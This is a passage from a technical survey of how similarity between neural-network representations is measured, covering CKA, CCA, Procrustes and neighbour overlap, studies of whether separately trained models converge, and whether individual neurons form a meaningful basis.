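One-to-one unit matching pairs each unit of X with a different unit of Y so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible. Reordering the units or multiplying each by its own positive number doesn't change the score, so this measure ignores the exact symmetries of a ReLU layer, but not rotation. For layers of different widths, *Measuring the Measures* (2025) uses a "soft" version that can divide one unit's weight among several partners.

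### A worked comparison

Suppose X records the activations of two units on four inputs, and the four activation points form a square: (½, ½), (½, −½), (−½, ½) and (−½, −½). The columns of X, one per unit, are centred and orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and their inner product is 0. We can change X by multiplying the first column by 10 or by rotating all four points by 45 degrees.

After the stretch, YᵀX has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 101. The denominator is √2 × √10,001 ≈ 141.4, so CKA is about 0.71. CCA is still 1 because its weights can undo the stretch. After the rotation, CKA is 1, but each new unit is an equal mixture of the two old ones, so its correlation with each is only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

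| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores one overall scale? | Ignores a separate scale for each unit? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | Score after the stretch | Score after the rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | In the predictor only | In the predictor only | 1 | 1 |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes d², after rescaling (0 = identical) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.45 | 0 |
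| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.87 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.71 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 2) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| One-to-one unit matching | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0.71 |

None of the seven measures depends on the order of the units. Neighbour overlap stays at 1 after the stretch only because four points are too few for the stretch to change any point's two nearest neighbours. Using an ordinary correlation between the distances instead of a rank correlation lowers the RSA score from 0.87 to 0.50.

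A representation and its stretched copy are identical according to CCA but clearly different according to CKA. Both results are correct, because the two measures capture different properties. The stretch doesn't affect what information a later linear layer could extract, but it does change which inputs the network places close together.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a linear map can generally turn its activations into any other set of activations, so every full-rank representation gets the same score. With 500 images and a layer of 1,000 units, CCA would typically give a perfect score when comparing a trained network with random noise. They also argue that the amount of variation along each direction matters, because gradient descent, the usual training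 method, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different random weights develop similar directions of large variation.

The first argument is a reason to use many more inputs than units. The second is a reason to prefer CKA for questions about what training produces, but it doesn't make CCA wrong for other questions. Two language models can make the same predictions even if their final-layer representations differ by an invertible linear map, so a CKA below 1 between those layers wouldn't be evidence that the models behave differently.

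### Tests of the measures

Invariances don't show which measure best tracks the differences that matter in trained networks. Researchers usually judge a measure by whether differences in behaviour correspond to differences in its score, the criterion stated in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024).

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation can be used for (sensitivity) and respond little to changes that don't (specificity). The paper tested specificity on pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing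 the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance performed better than PWCCA but worse than CKA.

To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's directions of variation one at a time, weakest first, until its distance from the original exceeded the distance between networks trained from two different seeds. As they did this, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining directions. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

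| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stood out | Classifier accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The stretched square shows why CKA is so insensitive. Its first unit has 100 times the variance of its second. If we delete the second unit, we lose half of the information about which corner is which, but the CKA between the original and the reduced version is 0.99995. CKA works with squared variances, so the strongest directions dominate. The squared Procrustes distance rises to 0.01, which is also small but about 200 times the drop in CKA. Mean CCA falls from 1 to 0.5 (counting the missing direction as zero) because it gives every direction the same weight. This equal weighting is also a weakness, because weak directions in real networks often contain noise that differs from seed to seed.

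Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure's distances predicted differences in performance. Averaged over the language tasks, the rank correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Procrustes was the most consistent, though rarely the best on any individual task.

A hundred BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary sentences alone (correlations of 0.46 to 0.57), and CKA did worst. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a fault in the specificity test therefore reflected real differences between models. On three harder sets of unusual inputs, however, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

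In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. Two of their six tests check whether the scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between networks trained from different random seeds. Three check whether the scores can separate groups of networks trained differently: on true or random labels, with or without a planted clue that gives away the answer, and with more or less distortion of the training examples. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

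No measure was best in every setting. CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which researchers seldom use, did best on images, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. In the planted-clue test, a measure's score on one network could be a poor guide to its score on another. On one graph network, CKA, RSA and Procrustes separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. PWCCA scored only 0.43 on that network but 0.99 on an image network.

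Rescaling representations before comparing them can also change the result. Klabunde and colleagues tested two forms of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale each representation to the same overall size. On the same graph network, the form with rescaling had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output, and the form without it had −0.18. On BERT, the form without rescaling was much better at identifying which models had memorised random labels (0.86 against 0.49). Whether overall size is arbitrary or informative seems to depend on the network and the question.

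Most of these tests concern information that can be extracted from a layer, which the network may not use. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, disabled groups of units and recorded how much the network's performance changed. Every measure they tested responded more to changes in what a linear classifier could decode than to changes in performance. Procrustes and CKA beat the CCA-based measures on average, but by a smaller margin when compared on performance. A high score is therefore better evidence that two layers contain the same information than that their networks rely on it.

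### Symmetric inputs can make equivalent codes look different

The invariances so far all involve changes to the activations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study harmless changes in the inputs. Suppose a network has to encode an object's orientation, and all orientations are equally common and important. Then it doesn't matter which orientation each neuron prefers, as long as the neurons together cover the circle. Shifting every neuron's preferred orientation by the same angle φ gives an equally good code, but this shift doesn't generally rotate the activations.

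Their simplest example has four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

| Stimulus | Activation when φ = 0° | Activation when φ = 45° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
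| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

In the first code, each of the four stimuli has its own neuron, and the inner product between neighbouring stimuli is 0. In the second, neighbouring stimuli share a neuron, and their inner product is 0.5. In general, the inner product between neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ. The linear CKA between the two codes on these stimuli is only 0.82, so a researcher might conclude that one network had learned separate categories and the other a mixed code.

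Yet a linear readout can recover the stimulus exactly from either representation. The first and third neurons prefer opposite directions, so subtracting one activation from the other restores the part of the cosine that the ReLU cut off. The second and fourth neurons give the sine in the same way. Together, the cosine and sine give the position on the circle for any φ, as long as the readout accounts for it.

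For any symmetry g of the inputs, replacing the code h(x) with h(g⁻¹x) only changes which stimulus gets which activation. If the input distribution, the task and the error measure all respect the symmetry, transforming the readout to match keeps the average error the same. The inner products between activations all stay the same only if a single rotation takes h(x) to h(g⁻¹x) for every x. Some architectures guarantee this, but ordinary networks don't.

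Switching to CCA would not solve the problem, because no linear map connects the two codes in the table either. When φ = 45°, the activations for the horizontal pair (0° and 180°) add up to (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71), and so do those for the vertical pair (90° and 270°). No linear rule can therefore separate the two pairs. When φ = 0°, the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) separate them perfectly. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth acknowledge that the codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all orientations alike. They call the effect a confound but not necessarily a defect, since a researcher may want to know whether a code is mixed.

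The effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added. If each neuron responds to half the circle and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity between two stimuli can vary with φ by at most (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. The effect remains large if the neurons respond to narrower ranges. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their input, 15 hidden neurons sometimes lined up along only four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. When training continued after the neurons had lined up, φ kept drifting, and so did the similarities between stimuli.

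Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, pairs that differed more in φ had much lower CKA (r = −0.91), but φ had no clear relation to reconstruction error (r = 0.03). The similarities between rotated images also varied with the starting angle in three standard vision models, including ResNet-18 and DINOv2. This shows only that the effect can occur in those models. Object recognition may not treat all orientations alike, and nobody has established how much symmetries distort published comparisons of large networks.

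A measure that ignored such changes would have to account for the symmetry of the inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth suggest that measures based on the geometry of the stimulus space might help. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) develops this approach, but these methods require complete knowledge of how the stimuli are distributed, which is rarely available for photographs or text.

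### Similarity as usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the choice of invariance part of the definition of similarity. They begin with a predictive family V, the set of functions that may be applied to a representation, such as all linear maps. The usable information that a representation Z carries about an answer Y is

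I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z),

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error (−log of the probability given to the right answer) that any function in V can achieve, first without Z and then with it. A representation may determine the answer completely but in such a tangled way that a linear function can use none of it.

Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the answer once the other is available. They are representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the input once the other is available. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega calculate how much of each representation's variance the best function in a chosen set V can predict from the other, and use the lower figure as the score. For the square and its stretched version, the score is 1 if V contains all linear maps, and 0.60 if V contains only rotations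 combined with one overall scale. Enlarging V can raise the score but never lower it, so similarity is defined only relative to a choice of V.

The definition also orders tasks by how detailed they are. If two representations are equivalent for telling 100 kinds of object apart, they are also equivalent for sorting the same objects into 20 broader groups, as long as V allows the extra grouping step. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, so two representations that are equivalent for reconstruction are equivalent for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can keep the same answer and discard different details.

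Researchers usually test functional similarity by stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map. Almudévar and Ortega show that stitching has to succeed in both directions to establish similarity. A layer's input can always be stitched to its output, because the layer itself maps one to the other, but no map back can recover information that the layer has discarded. In their experiments, stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

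Even successful stitching in both directions is evidence only about the task at hand. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports that clustered random noise can be stitched into networks trained on handwritten digits or photographs. If the noise forms one cluster per digit, a stitcher presumably only has to map each cluster to the region for one digit, which the later layers can already classify.

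Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks. In the fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely followed the score that allows rotations and one overall scaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), while SVCCA followed it less well (0.65). CKA can therefore serve as a low-compute substitute for that score. When the score was close to 1, stitched networks almost always kept at least 95% of the original accuracy, but many pairs with low scores did too. The study included no transformers and no comparisons between different architecture types, so the results may not apply to language models.

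The stitching results can be reconciled with Han's restored language models, which didn't recover their predictions despite a CKA of about 0.99. Stitching trains a map to suit the later layers, but a high CKA doesn't guarantee that the activations suit them. CKA can also stay at 0.99 after many weak directions are lost, as the deletion test showed.

### Matching the measure to the claim

A workable rule is to list the changes that would leave the claim true, then choose a measure that ignores those changes and as few others as possible.

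| Claim about two networks | Changes that would leave it true | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their final layers agree as far as equal predictions require | Any invertible linear map | CCA, with many more inputs than units |
| A linear rule can extract from one whatever it can extract from the other | Any invertible linear map | Linear regression in both directions |
| They place the same inputs close together and far apart | Rotation and overall scale | Procrustes, CKA, or RSA with Euclidean distances |
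| Each input has the same closest neighbours | Anything that keeps the neighbours | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
| Their individual units do the same work | Reordering and rescaling of units | One-to-one unit matching |
| They use the same information for a task | Any change that the later layers can absorb | Disabling units, together with stitching in both directions |

The rule sets no minimum score for counting two representations as the same. Ding and colleagues used the distance between networks trained from two different random seeds as a baseline, and claims that separately trained networks converge need a comparable one.

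A suitable measure can still mislead if the inputs are badly chosen. *Dogs aren't Cars* points out that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. If the images cover many categories, the score mostly reflects agreement about categories, and two networks can score highly just because both separate dogs from cars. In that comparison, the vision models that agreed most closely under CKA were the ones with the lowest capacity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) adds that similarity on one data set may not carry over to another. A general claim about how similar two networks are therefore needs scores from several sets of inputs, including sets drawn from a single category.

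## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representation?

Separately trained networks tend to represent the same inputs as broadly alike, even if one was trained on images and the other on text. Researchers dispute whether networks are converging on a single shared representation, and their answers depend on which similarity measure they use and how they correct it for chance. Networks that differ only in their random seed have largely unrelated coordinates. Rotating one network's activations onto another's makes most of their overall structure match, but many individual features still differ.

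### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks trained on images and networks trained on text improve, they come to represent the scene behind a photograph and its caption in similar ways. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

Their main test gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. They measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between the two models with k = 10, but divided the number of shared neighbours by k instead of by the number of inputs on at least one of the two neighbour lists. Better language models overlapped more with vision models.

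The overlap itself was low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and got 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give 0.01. They note that Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the world itself is not a representation, so it is unclear what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

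### Correcting for width and depth

Better models are usually wider and deeper, and width and depth can each raise the similarity score between representations that have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the apparent convergence this effect explains.

The width problem arises because even unrelated units correlate slightly by chance when the number of inputs is finite. CKA sums the squared inner products between units, so these correlations add up instead of cancelling. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly re-pairing n inputs as √(p₁p₂)/(n − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions over which each layer's variance is spread. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of effective dimension 100 score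 about 0.10 by chance, and two of dimension 300 score about 0.29. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width and is about 0.01 for k = 10 with the same number of inputs.

Deeper models can score higher by chance because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, just as the higher of two dice averages about 4.5 while a single die averages 3.5.

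To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give the range of scores that chance alone produces. If τ is the score that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, an observed score s becomes

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ),

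or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and for Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The global trend therefore weakened a lot but did not vanish by this measure. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but they did not agree on the distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on local neighbourhoods, not on a common global geometry. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things.

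### Relations or distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the contrast between their results.

For this reason, You and colleagues added a global measure that does not compare distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which joins all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length, and counted the links that each pair of trees shared. After the same calibration, this overlap generally rose with model ability, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. They infer that networks converge on both local and global relations between inputs, but not on distances.

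To test the second part, they gave a shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. A parameter, here called the tolerance, controls how steeply the credit falls:

| Tolerance | Credit for a shared link whose two lengths differ by 10% | Share of neighbour score kept | Share of tree score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
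| 0.01 | Less than 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule necessarily lowers scores, so the table alone doesn't show that distances fail to converge. The increase in scores with model ability also flattened at both scales, which is better evidence.

The case for global convergence is weaker than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image–text pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that both trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which would help explain the correlation of 0.968. The trees shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but there was no established trend with model size.

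Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. The calibration threshold tends to follow the layers with the largest effective dimension, even when the best match is between other layers. For example, if a larger model raises the best score from 0.40 to 0.50 but also raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40, the calibrated score falls from 0.20 to 0.17. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration reversed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Calibration did not reverse the trend when they instead compared layers chosen in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, and used the original study's preprocessing. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

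Shi and colleagues also prove that training objectives alone can produce shared neighbours without shared distances. They analysed two objectives for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar activations to inputs that occur together, using a simplified model with a finite set of inputs. With enough data, if one objective leads to a squared distance D between two inputs, the other leads to 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 1, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.26. Larger distances stay larger, so every input keeps its neighbours, but the ratio changes from 2 to 1.6 and CKA stays below 1 however much data there is. Some of their tests on ordinary trained networks contradicted predictions of their theory, so this explanation of the pattern is possible but not yet established.

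### How local is "local"?

In a collection of 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of an input are the nearest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two pictures of cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in both models simply because nothing else is close. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. It stayed roughly stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, so that they always compared the nearest 1%.

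With a larger collection, the test measures finer detail, and Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to this change. But agreement is still possible in the larger collections, where two vision models or two language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Image and text models therefore seem to arrange fine details differently, while models of the same kind share much more.

The tendency of better models to agree more also looks less general than it did in 2024. With a million images and k = 10, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original small test with 55 language models. Recent models did not continue the old trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, though they partly did on two tests of language modelling and common sense. The researchers kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might still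 allow higher agreement.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. When Koepke and colleagues used longer descriptions of ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models improved up to about 100–250 words, then levelled off. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models under CKA, which mainly reflects the strongest directions, but only 51–58% under RSA, which compares the ordering of all the distances. This is much stronger evidence for a shared coarse layout of categories than for convergence on one complete representation.

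### Are differences between seeds only a change of axes?

Shi and colleagues prove that even when two networks share the same architecture, data and objective, more data need not make their geometry agree. In a linear autoencoder trained without a penalty on large weights, the starting weights determine how much the hidden layer stretches each direction. With the penalty, the networks' hidden layers differ only by a rotation. Small weights had a similar effect in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

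In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether rotation accounts for the differences between real language models. The test used nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small transformer, trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one model's residual stream and applied it to the others. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature is present in an activation, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

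The SAE failed on the other models. Its average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative throughout the later layers. McCann then used the Procrustes method to fit a single rotation between each pair of models from their activations on the same text. Rotating the activations before applying the SAE raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports related evidence from models trained separately on different languages. A rotation was enough to retrieve the correct French counterpart of an English item about 98% of the time, and the remaining error lay mostly outside the main directions of variation.

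However, high explained variance is weak evidence that individual features match. In a much smaller model, McCann found that an SAE could rebuild random noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same average, variances and correlations as real activations. Rotated activations from another seed scored only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990. A rotation that only aligned the main directions of variation could therefore produce most of the recovery.

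A stricter test compares when each feature is active. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two models was close to zero before rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 afterwards. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features reached a correlation above 0.5. So rotation explains much, but not all, of the difference between seeds.

### Is the rotation random?

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. When each model had its own SAE, at least 99% of the decoder directions in the middle layers matched a direction in the other model's SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5, without any rotation. The best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. If one SAE's decoder directions were a randomly rotated copy of the other's, the best matches would average only about 0.16,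 given 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions.

McCann explains the conflict by proposing that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. This doesn't resolve it, because the decoder has to rebuild the activation in the same coordinates the encoder received. If the activations rotate, the directions that make them up should rotate too.

The SAEs may be highly similar because they all started from the same random directions and training moved them only a little. A dictionary with eight times as many directions as dimensions may be able to rebuild activations in many orientations without changing much. The similarity would then come from the shared starting point and would not be evidence of shared features. McCann reports no control for this. The suspicion is reasonable because Delisle and Tan found poor matches even between SAEs trained on the same model. If McCann's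 SAEs did start from different directions, their similarity would be strong evidence against a random rotation.

Directions with little variance raise a separate doubt. The Procrustes method minimises the total squared error, so such directions hardly affect the fit and noise may determine where the rotation R sends them. McCann's first test measures how far R is from the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis in place:

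‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R,

where d is the number of dimensions and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation tr R is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. If the two models shared ten directions exactly and noise determined the rest, the distance would be about 31.7, well outside the narrow range that McCann observed. Weak directions are therefore unlikely to be hiding many strong ones that already coincide.

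These results don't rule out a subtler relationship. Both models could put most of their variance into the same 50-dimensional subspace but orient it differently within that subspace. The trace would again be close to zero, and McCann's second test, which compares R's rotation angles with those of random rotations, would probably not detect the shared subspace either. Even shifting every axis by one place, which involves no randomness, gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread angles. McCann ruled out such reorderings separately, but reports no test restricted to high-variance directions.

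The method can detect related coordinates when they exist. Between an early and a late stage of training of the same Pythia model, the distance at one layer was only 16.8, which counts against the idea that weak directions make every fitted rotation look random. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the work, McCann asks for particular scrutiny of the claim that the rotation between different seeds' coordinates is uniformly random. That claim is unlikely to hold exactly, since *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found a small but consistent agreement between different models' native axes. The experiments support the weaker claim that different seeds produce largely unrelated coordinates, but not uniform randomness.

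### Matching without paired inputs

All these comparisons require knowing which activations belong to the same input. Jha and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement for text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole passages. Koepke and colleagues describe the method as translating between embedding spaces without paired examples by using cycle consistency, which means that translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original vector.

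Cycle consistency alone can't identify the right translation, because any invertible map satisfies it. The translated vectors must also be distributed like real vectors in the other space. Even then, a symmetric arrangement leaves more than one possible answer. If four inputs lie at the corners of a square, turning the square by 90 degrees preserves every distance but gives each corner the wrong partner. Matching therefore requires relations that are similar across models and irregular enough to distinguish the inputs. Matching is easier between two text models, because models of the same kind are much more alike in fine detail than text and image models are. Koepke and colleagues warn that unpaired matching between images and text has worked only in restricted settings.

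Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to identify neurons from their relations to one another. Each network recognised handwritten digits and had ten output neurons, one for each digit. For five networks with known labels, Lässig calculated the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every pair of output neurons, then averaged the five 10 × 10 tables. For each of ten other networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the output neurons and chose the one whose table was closest to the average.

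This method identified every output neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden neurons during training. In ordinary networks, it identified 38%, compared with 10% for guessing, even though the two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. Lässig suggests that dropout forces similar digits to share more features, which makes the pattern of similarities more distinctive. A separate decoder, trained on 800 networks and tested on 200 others, was also more accurate for dropout networks (75%) than for ordinary ones (25%).

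Dropout's advantage did not extend to the input neurons, where a decoder could predict how far a neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image better in ordinary networks (R² = 0.84) than in those with dropout (0.70). Symmetry also limited the method, as in the square. With only two output neurons, it did no better than chance, because the similarity between them is a single number that stays the same when they swap places.

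Lässig's method still needs labelled networks to build the reference table, so it does not determine a neuron's meaning from one network alone. It would also assign digits to the output neurons of a network trained on pictures of clothing, because some ordering always fits best. Another decoder distinguished digit networks from clothing networks 99.8% of the time when both kinds used dropout, but it was also trained on labelled examples.

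## Are individual neurons a better basis for description than other directions?

Two early studies of image-recognition networks gave opposite answers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron, then the images that scored highest along a random direction, which mixes all the neurons in random proportions. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, so Szegedy and colleagues saw no reason to prefer neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score for how closely the image regions that activate a unit match regions that people labelled with a concept. As Bau and colleagues gradually rotated a layer's activations, fewer concepts had a matching unit, although the rotation lost no information.

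The two results are compatible, because a person can find a theme in a handful of images chosen along almost any direction. A theme among the images that activate a neuron most is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is special, unless random directions do worse on the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about interpretability in general. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses detected responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper cites evidence that several popular methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

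Researchers usually find that neurons are a better basis for description than random directions, though only slightly better in the residual stream. Directions that a second network has learned compare better with neurons than random directions do.

### Superposition and the move away from neurons

Superposition lets a layer encode more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). A later layer can take the inner product of this activation with each feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which correctly shows that only the first feature is present.

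If the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same check gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The layer detects both features, but at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together, which is plausible for text, since most topics are absent from most sentences. It also makes the layer harder to interpret, because neurons no longer correspond to features. In this example, the first neuron responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others.

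A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If the layer encodes only two features, along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. Rotating by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions, because there are only two axes. Researchers who believed that superposition was common therefore needed more directions than there are neurons, which is what an SAE learns.

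Early attempts to describe neurons in language models seemed to confirm that neurons were a poor starting point. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

In theory, neurons need not be polysemantic. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) studies inputs produced by a few active causes out of a larger set. If there are enough neurons and their activations cannot be negative, the statistically best code aligns individual neurons with individual causes. If there are too few neurons, the best code spreads each cause over many of them. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs to encode, so it is unclear whether it has enough neurons.

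### MLP neurons and residual-stream axes

In a transformer, "neuron" can mean either a unit inside an MLP (multilayer perceptron) or a single coordinate of the residual stream. The MLP is the part of each block that reads from the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to each unit and writes the result back.

In many current language models the MLP is gated. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is

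a = σ(g) × u,

where σ is a smoothed version of a ReLU. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Both the function σ and the multiplication act on one neuron at a time, so the architecture itself privileges this basis, as in the earlier ReLU example.

Because u can be negative, a can be too, so the same neuron can add w for some inputs and subtract it for others. Researchers call these two behaviors the neuron's poles and often treat them as separate features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that when the neuron is strongly active, each pole responds most to a different input. For large g, σ(g) is close to g, so a is roughly g × u. The positive pole then responds most to the sum of the two input weight vectors, and the negative pole to their difference. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, which helps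 explain why the poles can have unrelated meanings.

A privileged basis is not necessarily meaningful, but training can make it so. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained MLPs on synthetic data divided into clusters and found neurons that had specialised in a single cluster. It then gave the same neurons random weight directions, keeping the weights' sizes, and effectively none of them passed the same threshold for specialisation. This is the comparison with random directions needed in light of Szegedy and colleagues' result, although the data were much simpler than language.

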